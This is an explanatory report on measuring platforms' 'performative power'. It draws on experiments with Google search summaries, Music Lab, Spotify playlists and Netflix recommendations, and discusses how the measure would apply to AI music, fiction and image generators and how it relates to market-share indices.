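Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. For each of those searches, people made an average of 0.61 clicks to outside websites when the extension hid the summary and 0.38 when they could see it, a drop of about 38%. In the other searches, where the extension had nothing to hide, the two groups clicked at nearly the same rate. In a later account, Agarwal and Sen reported a drop of 39.8%. Nearly all of the drop came from summaries at the very top of the page. Google chooses where to put summaries, so differences in the kind of question could explain part of that pattern.

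Agarwal and Sen's experiment improves on Powermeter by assigning each person, rather than each search, to a version of the page. Each participant therefore had up to two weeks to get used to it, and the result includes any effect of one search on the next. Participants who lost the summaries searched as often as those who kept them and were as satisfied with their searches.

In the terms of the definition, the population is all the searches in the study, the outcome is the number of clicks to outside websites, and the action is removing the summaries. Removal adds about 0.24 clicks per search in 42% of searches, so Google's performative power is at least 0.1 clicks per search, subject to sampling error. This again assumes no interference between people. It also leaves out the response of publishers, who might write more if Google removed the summaries for everyone and their sites got more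 visitors.

Regulators have not adopted the measure, and the newest European law gives them little need for it. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the European Commission applied the Digital Markets Act, an EU law with special rules for the largest platforms, and ruled that Google Search ranks Alphabet's own services, including shopping, flights and games, more favourably than similar services from other companies. Alphabet objected that the Commission had produced no evidence of harm. According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, the Commission answered that it had no duty to investigate the effects of the conduct, and it fined Alphabet €460 million without doing so.

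Measurement could still matter for the remedy, because the same law requires a platform to show that its compliance measures are effective. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had proposed their method for this purpose as well as for investigations. So far the public has only Google's own account of the effects. When Google changed its European results in September 2026, it warned that the changes made search worse. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that every figure behind that warning came from Google.

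## How strongly does promotion change what people listen to?

Music listeners influence one another much more than search engine users do. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from Music Lab, a website sociologists built to run the same small music market several times.

### Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts offered visitors 48 songs by bands that almost nobody knew. A visitor picked a song from a menu, listened to it, rated it from one to five stars and could then download it for free. The researchers ran the experiment twice between October 2004 and March 2005, with 14,341 people in all, most of them young Americans.

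Each time, they randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an "independent" world, where the menu gave only the names of the bands and songs. They split the rest among eight other worlds, where the menu also showed how often people in the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. In the first run, every visitor saw the songs in a random order. In the second, the eight worlds listed them from most to least downloaded.

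*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that visitors followed the counts. When the menu showed counts but was in random order, a visitor had about a 20% chance of listening to the leading song in her world, compared with 7% for a song of average popularity. When the menu was sorted by the counts, the leading song's chance was almost 50%. People in the independent world of that run heard 3.9 of the 48 songs on average, so a typical song had about an 8% chance. Showing the counts and sorting by them therefore raised the leading song's chance by roughly 40 percentage points. It didn't make people listen to more songs (they heard 3.5 on average), so the leading song gained at the expense of the others.

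Success also became more unequal. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has nearly all of them. It was 0.19 in the independent world of the second run and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the eight worlds with sorted menus.

Different worlds also had different hits. Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. For example, if a song had 6% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another, the difference was four percentage points. The average difference was larger among the worlds with counts than between random halves of the independent world. It was about 50% larger again with sorted menus, although that increase fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The songs that did best in the independent world never did very badly elsewhere,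 and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

So a service that sorts songs by popularity can make success more unequal without being able to choose which song succeeds. Eight markets with the same rule produced different hits, so an investigator who compared one sorted market with one unsorted market could easily mistake luck for an effect of sorting. For questions about which songs succeed, the sample size in the second run is closer to eight, the number of markets, than to 5,746, the number of people in them.

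The counts seem to have changed which songs people tried more than how much they liked them. In the second run, 40% of listens led to a download when people could see the counts and 38% when they couldn't. The average ratings were 3.3 and 3.2 stars. In a later run with 2,930 older and more international participants, the download rates were further apart, at 19% with the counts and 14% without. That gap may not reflect a change of opinion, since the counts led people to songs that others had liked and that they would probably have liked anyway.

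*Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) used the same design with AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals and again found different trends in different groups.

### Why a trial on some listeners can mislead

Music Lab's visitors broke the no-interference assumption whenever they followed the download counts, because each download changed what later visitors saw. Suppose a service promotes a song to a random half of its listeners, and the promotion alone raises their chance of playing it by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that each 10-point rise in the song's overall popularity raises everyone's chance by another 3 points, because people look at the charts. Both halves get this second increase, so it cancels out when the investigator compares them, and the investigator measures an effect of 10 points. If the service promoted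 the song to everyone, the total rise would be 10/(1 − 0.3), or about 14 points, so the trial's result would be a valid lower bound but about 4 points below the full effect.

Other listeners' choices can also weaken the effect of a promotion. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes a process in which many people choose the most popular option, but enough choose the better one to raise its relative popularity. This leads others to choose it too, until it becomes the most popular. If a service pushed a weak song to the top of everyone's chart, the effect might fade in the same way. A trial on a few listeners could keep showing the full effect, because their choices would hardly change the chart. Its result would then be too high to serve as a lower bound.

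Which of these happens probably depends on the songs and on how the service presents them. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues report a later experiment in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, which found that social influence need not make success unpredictable. The safest approach is to randomise whole groups of people who influence each other, as Music Lab did with its worlds and Google did with cities.

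### What a place on a Spotify playlist is worth

Researchers can't run several copies of Spotify and compare them, and comparing songs on and off its playlists would be misleading because its editors choose songs they expect to do well. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2020), in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, instead looked for sudden changes in a song's daily streams when a big playlist added or dropped it. They assume that a song's own popularity changes smoothly from day to day, so they attribute a sudden change on that day to the playlist.

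Kane Brown's "What Ifs" joined Today's Top Hits, then Spotify's most-followed playlist, on 5 October 2017, and its streams in the United States rose by roughly 100,000 a day. When the playlist dropped the song four weeks later, its daily streams fell by about the same amount. Aguiar and Waldfogel's estimates, based on all the songs that joined or left the list, imply that being on it gives a song about 260,000 extra streams a day worldwide. Over an average stay of about 75 days, that comes to 19.4 million streams, almost a quarter of the average total for songs on the list.

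This effect is big for a musician, worth about $77,000 in payments from Spotify, but small for a listener. The list had 18.5 million followers, so each song gained about 0.014 plays per follower per day, or about one extra play per follower over its whole stay. Some of those plays may have come from people who didn't follow the list. But Spotify could replace all 50 or so songs at once, which would move around 0.7 plays per follower per day if the effects simply added up. Nobody has tested this, and followers might abandon a list full of songs they didn't want.

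The main weakness of the method is that other playlists often add a song at about the same time, so they may have caused some of the jump. This matters less when measuring Spotify's power than when measuring a single playlist's, because Spotify ran all 25 of the most-followed playlists.

Aguiar and Waldfogel also ran a test that doesn't involve editors. Spotify's Global Top 50 lists the songs with the most streams a day or two earlier. Streams usually fall by about 2% from one rank to the next, but they fell by 6% between 50th and 51st place, so appearing on the list added about 4%. Since the list only shows what others have been playing, the result looks like a mild version, in a real market, of the effect of Music Lab's download counts. Some of the increase, though, must come from the list's followers who just press play.

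*Platform Power Struggle* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, 2024), a later study of 3,267 playlists for new music, estimates that every thousand playlist followers add 6.6 streams a day to a song. By early 2020 these playlists accounted for 16% of streams among the daily top 200 songs, up from 12% in 2017. This share is closer to a measure of performative power because it covers many placements at once, but calculating it assumes that the effects of separate placements can be added together. It also includes playlists that record labels and others run.

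The same study describes an experiment in which Pandora, an internet radio service, found that it could play more or less of any major record company's music without much complaint from listeners. Pandora ran the experiment for a legal proceeding over royalties, where it stood to gain from showing that it didn't need any one company. Still, the result is plausible for a service whose listeners don't choose the songs.

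### Experiments inside streaming services

Streaming services can directly randomise what they promote. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast. For two weeks in 2019, all of them saw a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. For one group, Spotify filled the row with the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same age, gender and country. For the other group, a model picked ten podcasts based on each person's music listening.

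The personalised row raised podcast streams per person from 0.077 to about 0.099, an increase of 29%. Among people who played any podcasts, those with the personalised row each listened to a narrower range of categories, but differed more from one another in what they played.

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), all Netflix employees at the time, report a much larger experiment in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. It ran at Netflix in early 2025 and included 8.56 million subscribers. For 60 days, some subscribers had a frozen recommendation system while others received every routine update. The updates increased total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles, with little change for the most obscure ones.

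Aridor and colleagues also write that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix. That figure isn't a measure of Netflix's performative power, because the share of viewing that starts from a recommendation can be much larger than the share that recommendations cause. Someone who clicks on a series on the home page might have searched for it if it hadn't been there.

Music services publish smaller tests of the same kind. In May 2026, NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese service, added a new source of candidates to its recommender for a random group of users. *Multi-Modal Causal Disentanglement for Multi-Domain Sequential Audio Recommendation* (2026) reports that time spent on songs per session rose by 1.0% over two weeks. *Progressive Semantic Residual Quantization for Multimodal-Joint Interest Modeling in Music Recommendation* (2025) reports a similar test in which complete plays rose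 by 0.95% and listening to newly released tracks rose by 3.05%.

These effects are small partly because engineers were testing improvements to systems that already worked well. A service that wanted to steer its listeners could do much more, for instance by removing a genre from its recommendations. A 1% rise in listening time could also hide a much larger change in which songs people heard.

The table restates four of these results in the terms of the definition, with the absolute difference as the distance. The bounds are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared. Every bound except the first depends on the no-interference assumption or something close to it.

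| | Population | Action and starting point | Outcome | Lower bound on performative power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music Lab, second run | Visitors to the site | Show download counts and sort by them, instead of a random order without counts | Chance of hearing the leading song | About 0.4 |
| Today's Top Hits | Followers of the playlist | Add a song, instead of leaving it off | Plays of that song per day | About 0.014 |
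| Spotify podcasts | Subscribers new to podcasts | Personalise the row, instead of showing popular podcasts | Podcast streams in two weeks | About 0.022 |
| NetEase | Users of the service | Add a source of candidates to the existing recommender | Time spent on songs per session | 1.0% of the usual time |

Netflix's experiment would give a bound too, with each subscriber's viewing of hits, middling titles and obscure ones as the outcome.

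### What happened after the promotion ended

A song loses most of the plays it gained from Today's Top Hits when it leaves the list. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that the drop on leaving is 82% as large as the gain on joining, and that both appear within about three days. Many followers apparently use the list like a radio station and play whatever is on it.

New Music Friday, a set of national playlists that introduce new songs, has a more lasting effect. Aguiar and Waldfogel compared how the same song did in countries where Spotify had ranked it differently, to separate the effect of the ranking from the quality of the song. Ranking first rather than fiftieth raised a song's chance of reaching the country's daily top 200 by almost 50 percentage points. Without the correction for quality, the difference was over 80 points, so much of the apparent effect came from editors picking good songs.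 Songs stay on the list for only a week, but for those in the top five the effect was still visible 100 days later.

The podcast experiment suggests the opposite. Holtz and colleagues followed the two groups for another two and a half months and found that the differences shrank quickly and in some cases vanished. Neither group had the personalised row for the first few weeks of this period. The later part is less informative, because Spotify gave the row to everyone in late May, which would have let the group that had not had it before catch up.

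During the experiment, the personalised row had also raised podcast streams from other parts of the app by 10%, which Holtz and colleagues take as a sign that recommendations might affect preferences. A simpler explanation is that anyone who wanted another episode had to find it elsewhere in the app, because the row disappeared once a person had played any podcast.

Even the lasting effect of New Music Friday may not be a shift in taste. A listener who discovers a song there and plays it for months may have always liked that kind of song but not known about this one. Other playlists may also have added the song, in which case its promotion continued. To show a shift in taste, researchers would need a record of what the listener chose among songs that were all new to her, and none of these researchers had one.

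## What would performative power mean for a music, fiction or image generator?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of performative power for a generator of music, fiction or images. The formula would stay the same, but an investigator would again have to choose a population, an action set, an outcome and a distance. These choices are harder than they were for search, where everybody gets a list of links and clicks on one.

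### Who might change?

Someone who types a request into a song generator may be a listener or a creator, whereas viewers and creators are separate groups on a video site. She might play the song once and forget it, or publish it under her own name. Other people hear generated songs without asking for one. Human musicians may respond by imitating the generated songs or moving to a genre with less competition.

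A change to the generator can reach these people by different routes. According to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), the singer-songwriter Ali Gatie uses Suno to turn rough ideas into demos and then finishes the songs with his producers. If a new model gave his demos a different rhythm, some of it might survive into the finished songs. His fans would then hear it even if they had never used Suno, and a study of only Suno's users would miss them.

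### What could the firm change?

The most drastic action is to replace the model. According to Suno's *v6 FAQ*, users can keep working on songs they made with older models, but only v6 models can produce the new versions. Suno also moved users' custom models to v6 automatically. Midjourney users have more choice. According to Midjourney's *Version*, they can set an older version as their personal default, so a new version affects only those who accept it.

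A firm can also change the default style without changing the model. In its standard mode, Midjourney adds "its own creative touch" (Midjourney, *Raw*), which users can switch off. A separate stylize setting runs from 0 to 1,000 and defaults to 100. Midjourney warns that higher values give more artistic pictures that may stray from the prompt. Raising the default to 300 would require no new training.

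Generators usually offer several candidates, so a firm could change the order in which the candidates appear. Suno makes two songs for each request, and Midjourney makes four pictures, according to Midjourney's *Getting Started Guide*. Sudowrite, a writing tool for fiction, shows two continuations of a story by default, and users can ask for one to six.

Order probably matters less here than in search, because the candidates all come from the same request. Suppose a song generator offers two candidates per request. For 30% of requests, one is an acoustic song and the other a dance song, and users keep whichever comes first 55% of the time. If the order used to be random, always putting the dance song first would raise its share from 50% to 55% in those requests, but by only 1.5 percentage points across all requests. The firm could raise the share of dance songs more by generating ten candidates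 and showing the two that sound most like dance music.

Finally, the firm could change the training reward, the score the model is trained to raise. In *Version 8.2*, its announcement of a new model, Midjourney thanked users for rating images, and Suno told Axios that v6 incorporates "preference learnings" from earlier models. Sudowrite measured clichés while training its fiction model, Muse, and removed them from the output. This action would be the hardest for an investigator to study, because a new reward reaches users only as part of a new model in which much else may also have changed. To isolate the reward's effect, the firm would have to train two models that differ only in the reward.

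### What would the investigator record?

The most direct outcome is which songs users save, which pictures they download or which paragraphs they insert into a story. The firm has records of this, but outsiders see only part of it. Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music*, collected 101,953 songs from the public pages of Suno and a rival, Udio, between May and October 2024. The collection contains songs that users made public, but not the candidates they rejected. If dance songs became more common in it, users might be picking them more often, or the generators might be making more of them.

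To measure an effect on the wider audience, the outcome should cover everything people listen to, read or look at. To measure a shift in taste, it would be what people choose later, with no generator present. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (Chitiva and Hernandez, 2026) cites a 2023 field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues in which the feed algorithm of the social network X moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after the algorithm was off. Musical taste may not behave like political opinion, but a study of a generator could also check whether a shift persists once the generator is gone.

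For human artists, the outcome is the work they go on to make. They may take a year or more to respond to the generator, and they may respond in opposite ways. One songwriter might copy the generator's ballads while another gives up ballads because there are too many of them. The average number of ballads could stay the same, but performative power would include both changes.

### One change with three scores

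In an invented example, a song generator switches its default from acoustic to dance. Among the generated songs that each user keeps, the acoustic share falls from 50% to 40%, the dance share rises from 30% to 40%, and jazz stays at 20%. These are the same figures as in the earlier music service example, where the shares covered everything a user played.

| Question | Population | Outcome | L1 distance |
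|---|---|---|---|
| Does the default change what users keep? | Users of the generator | Genre shares of the generated songs they keep in the first month | 0.20 |
| Does it change what the country listens to? | All music listeners | Genre shares of all their listening in the first month, of which generated songs are 3% | 0.006 |
| Does it change what users like? | Users of the generator | Genre shares of their choices among unfamiliar human-made songs, three months later and without the generator | 0.02 |

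The 0.006 is 3% of 0.20. This assumes that the generated songs people hear change genre in the same proportions as the songs users keep, and that the other 97% of listening stays the same. The 0.02 would arise if users chose 50% acoustic songs, 30% dance and 20% jazz after three months with the acoustic default, but 49%, 31% and 20% after three months with the dance default, a change of genre in one choice out of a hundred.

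All three scores are correct because they describe different people or different choices. A firm that wants to know whether its new default works needs the score of 0.20. A radio regulator who worries about what music the country listens to needs 0.006, and a psychologist who studies taste needs 0.02. None of them could calculate the other two scores from their own without further assumptions.

The 0.006 also isn't a lower bound, even if the 0.20 is exact. The rule for lower bounds multiplies an effect by a share of people, but the 3% is a share of listening, and changes in one part of a person's listening can offset changes in another. Someone who hears more generated dance music might get tired of it and play less dance music by human artists, which could leave her overall genre shares unchanged.

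The taste shift could eventually matter more than the direct effect of 0.006. If every listener's choices among human-made songs moved by 0.02 in the same direction, the taste shift alone would move all listening by 0.97 × 0.02, or about 0.019, three times the direct effect. If only the generator's users changed, and they did a tenth of the country's listening, the taste shift would add about 0.002.

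### How far apart are two styles?

The L1 distance suits genre shares, as long as everyone uses the same convention. Wei and colleagues use total variation, which is half the L1 distance and would make the three scores 0.10, 0.003 and 0.01.

A more serious problem is deciding which genre a song belongs to. The firm can change the style tags attached to each song, which are the obvious labels. Casini and colleagues found that when a user named a real artist, Udio replaced the name with generic tags, whereas Suno blocked such names. Suno's newer Variety slider also works by altering the user's style description. If an investigator took the genre from the rewritten tags, a change in the rewriting software would look like a change in the music even if every song sounded the same. Having listeners label the songs without seeing the tags would be safer.

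Genres also miss a lot. A new model could make every acoustic song slower and more polished without changing a single genre share. To pick up such changes, an investigator could use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar songs or pictures get similar lists. Researchers often compare two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

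Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows that the lists represent. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Measuring distance as one minus the cosine can violate the triangle inequality, a rule that the definition of performative power relies on. Under this rule, the distance between two points can't exceed the sum of their distances from a third. If two alternative models would turn a listener's average style 45 degrees from today's in opposite directions, each is at a distance of about 0.29 from today, but they are at a distance of 1 from each other. Changing the starting point from today's model to one of the alternatives would therefore more than triple the firm's measured power, whereas with a proper distance it can at most double. Using the angle itself as the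 distance avoids the problem, because the alternatives are then 45 degrees from today and 90 degrees from each other.

Embeddings also need checking against human judgement. Jahani and colleagues used embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and text together, to measure how closely people had reproduced a picture. They got consistent results when they repeated their analyses with DreamSim, a measure that agrees more closely with human judgement. This supports using CLIP to measure overall resemblance, but its embeddings also depend on what a picture shows. A watercolour of a cat might well be closer to a photograph of a cat than to a watercolour of a harbour, in which case the embeddings would be useless for measuring style.

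Even a good embedding can pick out patterns other than style. Casini and colleagues used one to sort the text of users' requests into 81 clusters, which they checked and renamed by hand. Many clusters corresponded to genres or instruments, but one group consisted of requests apparently written from a template by an outside program. These requests were so alike that they distorted the map and had to be removed. A purely automatic analysis might have counted them as a new style.

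To check a style embedding, an investigator could show people two pairs of songs, ask which pair differs more in style, and count how often they choose the pair with the larger angle between its embeddings. She should include songs from each new model, because the embedding network may not have been trained on anything like them. She should also measure the angle between two batches of songs from the same model. If that angle is typically five degrees, an angle of six degrees between an old model and a new one is hardly any change.

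### Songs, serial fiction and pictures

The table gives one possible set of choices for each kind of generator, based on current products.

| | Songs | Serial fiction | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | People who make songs with Suno | Readers of serials that authors draft with Sudowrite | People who make pictures with Midjourney |
| Starting point | The Variety slider's present default | Muse as the default model | Version 8.1 as the default |
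| Action | Start the slider at 0 | Make a general-purpose model the default | Make version 8.2 the default |
| Outcome | Genre shares of the songs each person keeps in a month | Share of the serials each reader finishes that end happily | Average style of the pictures each person downloads in a month |
| Distance | L1 | Absolute difference | Angle between style embeddings, checked by people |

The song generator Suno advises users who want full control of their style tags to reduce the rewriting slider to 0, which suggests that it normally starts higher. Starting it at 0 would show how much of the variety in people's songs comes from the rewriting. This change would probably most affect people who type short descriptions.

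Sudowrite advertises its fiction model, Muse, as free of ordinary models' bias toward happy endings. Any effect of a different default on what readers finish would depend on authors, who choose between the suggestions and can rewrite them. Sudowrite shows inserted text in purple until the author edits it, so the company could also record how much of that text remains unedited in the finished draft.

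When an author asks for a continuation of a serial, Sudowrite's model can take in up to 20,000 words before the cursor and up to 20,000 more from earlier chapters that the author has linked. A gloomy chapter 3 therefore becomes part of the input for chapter 4. Even if the firm restored the old default after a month, the story might stay gloomy although neither the author's taste nor the readers' had changed. An investigator should assign each serial to one default from its first chapter and never switch it, because alternating defaults between odd and even chapters would mix their effects.

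When Midjourney replaced version 7 of its image generator with version 8.1 as the default, it wrote in *V8.1 is now the default model* that aesthetics would stay consistent. For version 8.2, it promised images that were more "creative, bold, sophisticated, edgy and fresh". If the company is right, the same measurement should give a smaller angle for the change to 8.1 than for the change to 8.2. According to the online guide *AI Image Generation*, version 8.1 was the default only from 10 June to 23 July 2026. That is long enough to see a change in downloads but far too short to see how illustrators respond.

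Version 8.2 also fits its pictures more closely to each user's taste, especially for people who have rated many images. In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm has the most performative power when it can tailor its decisions to each person. A personalised generator could move one user toward bright colours and another toward dark ones. These changes could cancel out in an average over all users, so an investigator would need to estimate them for separate groups.

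### Who is steering when the user writes the prompt?

The firm can have power even over songs that people ask for themselves, because a prompt leaves most decisions to the model. Users who don't want a dance song can type "acoustic" and try again, but they still specify only a small part of the result. In the collection of Casini and colleagues, the median prompt was around 80 characters long, or perhaps a dozen words, for a song with a melody, a singer and several instruments. Willison (2023), in *Midjourney 5.1*, reported that Midjourney promoted that version in 2023 as "more opinionated" and much easier to use with short prompts.

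People also struggle to get what they want when they know exactly what it is. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) showed 277 people pictures made by an image model and asked them to reproduce the pictures with the same model, so each task was within the model's ability. The experiment used 554 pictures from ten models. Each person had five tries at a picture, and other people rated the results as unsatisfactory 60% of the time.

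Trying again helped only a little. In 62% of cases, the fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers also had a program rewrite people's first prompts without any knowledge of the target, and this achieved more than half of that improvement. Much of what looks like a user steering the model may therefore be random variation between attempts. Newer models probably do better, as Suno and Midjourney both say that theirs follow detailed instructions more closely.

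Vafa and colleagues split a user's disappointment into two parts. The producibility gap is the difference between what she wants and the best thing the model can make. The steerability gap is the difference between that best thing and what she actually gets. These gaps put a limit on the firm's power over users who know what they want. If w is the picture a user wants, and she would get a from one version and b from another, then

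dist(a, b) ≤ dist(a, w) + dist(w, b)

The two versions can give her very different pictures only if at least one of them leaves her far from w. So better control for users would reduce the firm's power over what they keep, provided every version the firm could deploy offers that control. Closing the steerability gap isn't enough by itself. Vafa and colleagues point out that a model that can make only one picture is perfectly steerable, because every user gets the best picture it can make. A firm with two such models could still decide which picture everyone gets.

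The limit also depends on w staying the same, so it doesn't apply to someone who has no picture in mind, or whose idea of what she wants changes as she sees the model's output.

A firm can also change what users get by rewriting their prompts. In the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, one group used DALL-E 3 with its normal setting, under which a language model rewrites each prompt before the image model receives it. The participants didn't know about the rewriting. OpenAI intended it to make pictures better, but it removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 at reproducing the target.

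A user's control and a firm's power can both be large. The user has control to the extent that different requests give her different results. The firm has power to the extent that she would end up with something different if she used another model. Vafa and colleagues found that people improved their pictures more than twice as much when they could choose among suggested images instead of rewriting text. Such a system gives users more control, but the firm decides which images to suggest.

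### Another version or no generator?

Most of the comparisons so far have been between two versions of a generator. The simplest method is to give both versions the same prompt, as Willison did with a request for pelicans having a tea party. This shows how the output changes but not how people would change their requests, as they did with DALL-E 3. Measuring performative power requires letting people use each version themselves. Outsiders can still arrange this with Midjourney's older versions but no longer with Suno's.

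Comparing versions of a generator can miss an effect that they all share. Suppose people would spend 30% of their listening time on dance music if the generator had never existed, 38% if they used it with the acoustic default, and 40% if they used it with the dance default. Switching defaults changes the share by only two percentage points, which makes the firm's power look small. But the generator has raised the share by eight or ten points, depending on the default, perhaps because even its acoustic songs have a strong beat.

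The comparison with no generator requires measuring different outcomes. Without a generator, nobody keeps any generated songs, so there are no genre shares to compare. The investigator would have to record something that people do either way, such as all their listening or the songs they write by any method. The result would also include the product's usefulness. If somebody who can't play an instrument makes fifty songs with a generator, their outcome has changed a great deal, though the firm may not have influenced what kind of songs they were.

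"No generator" can mean that one firm's generator disappears or that all of them do. If Suno alone disappeared, many of its users would move to Udio and go on making similar songs, so the difference, which measures Suno's own power, might be small. If every song generator disappeared, they would have to pick up a guitar, go back to human-made music or find another hobby, and the difference would measure the effect of the whole technology.

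In the invented example that scored 0.02, the investigator takes the generator away before measuring people's choices, but everyone has already spent three months with one default or the other. The score therefore measures the difference between the two defaults, not the effect of having a generator at all. If both defaults had made people fonder of dance music by the same amount, the score would have been zero. To detect that shared effect, the investigator would need to randomly assign a third group to go without the generator.

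## Does a large market share give a generator power over its audience?

A firm can hold most of a market and still have little performative power, either because its users would leave before they let it change them or because few other people hear what its users make. Most people who release AI-generated songs seem to make them with Suno, for example, but that share alone doesn't show that Suno has great power over what the public hears. Economists' existing measures of market power can therefore differ greatly from performative power.

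### Prices and market shares

The Lerner index measures how far a firm can raise its price above its marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer. It equals the difference between price and marginal cost, divided by the price. If a song generator charges €10 a month and each extra subscriber costs it €6, the index is 0.4. With perfect competition, rivals would push the price down to €6 and the index to zero.

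This generator could change what its subscribers make by switching its default from acoustic to dance. It could do so without changing its price or costs, so its Lerner index would stay at 0.4. Hardt and colleagues also point out that nobody is sure what a perfectly competitive digital market would look like, so the index has no clear benchmark there.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) measures how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share, so shares of 50, 30 and 20 give 3,800, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Hardt and colleagues object that a large share indicates power only if customers are slow to switch. Opening an account on a digital service is usually free and takes a minute, and a count of accounts gives an abandoned one the same weight as one in daily use.

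Performative power is measured from what people do, so it reflects habits that neither index measures, such as sticking to one service or struggling to stop using it.

### What people will do to keep a service

Hardt and colleagues study how power depends on the market using a model called strategic classification, in which people change something about themselves to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. Suppose a streaming service accepts a song only if people, not software, performed a certain percentage of it. Acceptance is worth €100 to a musician, who could earn €60 by selling the song on her own website. The service therefore offers her a surplus of €40 over her outside option, and she will spend up to that amount to meet the rule. If meeting it costs more, she will use her website. If each extra percentage point of human performance costs her €2, the service can get her to add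 at most 20 points.

The general result is an upper bound on performative power:

P ≤ 2LΔγ

Here Δγ is the surplus, €40 in the example. L converts costs into distances and is the largest change possible per unit of cost, here half a percentage point per euro. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 × 40, or 40 percentage points. The bound includes the 2 because the model counts costs from the song the musician would have made with no rule. Today's rule may already have led her to make €40 worth of changes to that song, and a new rule could lead her to make €40 worth in another direction instead.

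If the website also earned her €100, the surplus and the bound would both be zero, even if the service were the only one in the world.

Personalization also adds power in this model. Suppose the service has no rule yet, and three musicians have songs that are 10%, 50% and 70% human. If the service required 70%, the first musician would give up because she would have to spend €120, the second would add 20 points, and the third would change nothing because she already complies. The average change is 6.7 points, and no other single rule does better. But if the service could set separate requirements of 30%, 70% and 90%, all three musicians would add 20 points. Hardt and colleagues prove that full personalization lets a firm obtain from each person the largest change that she would accept.

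### Two rivals can have no power, or half each

Now suppose two streaming services are equally good, and every musician goes to the one with the easier rule. If one service makes its rule stricter, the musicians all go to the other, whose rule is the same as before, so nobody changes a song. If it makes its rule more lenient, musicians do change their songs, because they can stop spending money on human performers. But Hardt and colleagues show that at equilibrium, competition has already made both rules as lenient as they can be without losing the firms money. They exclude money-losing rules from the action set, so each firm's performative power is zero.

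The result resembles that of Bertrand competition in economics, where two sellers of the same product are enough to push its price down to cost. But a firm with rich investors can lose money for years, and an investigator who allowed for such losses would find that each service had some power.

Hardt and colleagues also consider a market in which people don't shop around and each person picks one of C firms at random. A change to one firm's model then reaches her with probability 1/C, so each firm has 1/C of a monopolist's power, by the same reasoning as the decomposition rule. If a monopolist's dance default would move listening by an L1 distance of 0.2, the same default at one of four equal firms would move it by 0.05. If all four firms adopted it together, they would again move listening by 0.2. Hardt and colleagues mention common ownership, where the same investors hold shares in all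 the firms, as one reason firms might act together.

The table compares these cases with the HHI.

| Market | HHI | One firm's power, as a fraction of the power of a monopolist with no alternative |
|---|---|---|
| One firm, and people have no alternative | 10,000 | 1 |
| One firm, but doing without it is just as good | 10,000 | 0 |
| Two firms, and people always take the better offer | 5,000 | 0, if neither firm may lose money |
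| Two firms, and people never switch | 5,000 | 1/2 |
| Four firms, and people never switch | 2,500 | 1/4 |

Market share is a good guide to power in the rows where people never switch. In the others it is useless.

### Where generators don't fit the theory

The model of strategic classification fits a musician trying to get into a catalogue well, but it mostly doesn't fit someone making songs with a generator, because she isn't trying to pass a test and the generator makes most of the changes.

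A generator may have the most power over the choices its users care about least, because the bound P ≤ 2LΔγ depends on people resisting changes that make them worse off. Suppose Farid generates background music for cooking and doesn't care whether it is acoustic or dance. If the firm switches his default, the genre of everything he hears changes, but he is no worse off. L is then infinite, and the bound no longer limits the firm's power. An equally good rival with an acoustic default doesn't protect him, since he has no reason to move to it.

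The theorem about two rivals also assumes that users lose nothing by switching. A long-time user of Suno may have custom models there, as well as the record of her habits that its magic wand uses, and she probably can't take them with her. Generators are imperfect substitutes in other ways too. Wieduwilt's *9 in 10 commercially released AI tracks* reports that Udio stopped letting users download their songs after it signed deals with major record companies. Someone who wants to release her music therefore can't switch to Udio.

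Another assumption is that what people would do if left alone never changes. The assumption fails if their tastes change. If a generator moved users a little and they came to like the result, it could then move them a little further from their new starting point. The total shift could go far beyond the bound even if each step stayed within it.

The argument about personalization is stronger because it depends little on tests. For any outcome, a firm that can choose a separate action for each person can shift the average at least as much as a firm that must treat everyone alike. This assumes that people don't influence one another, since otherwise the separate effects may not add up.

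### Half of the new songs, a sliver of the listening

Music is useful for testing whether a large share of supply brings power over an audience, because streaming services can count both the songs they receive and the songs people play. The French service Deezer runs a detector for songs made entirely by AI and publishes the results. It receives nearly 90,000 such songs a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, but they account for only 1 to 3% of streams, according to the company's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

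Many of those streams have no human listener. Deezer found that up to 85% of them were fraudulent in 2025, meaning that somebody had manipulated the play counts, usually to collect royalties. If 85% is right and still applies, genuine plays of AI songs are 15% of that 1 to 3%, or 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

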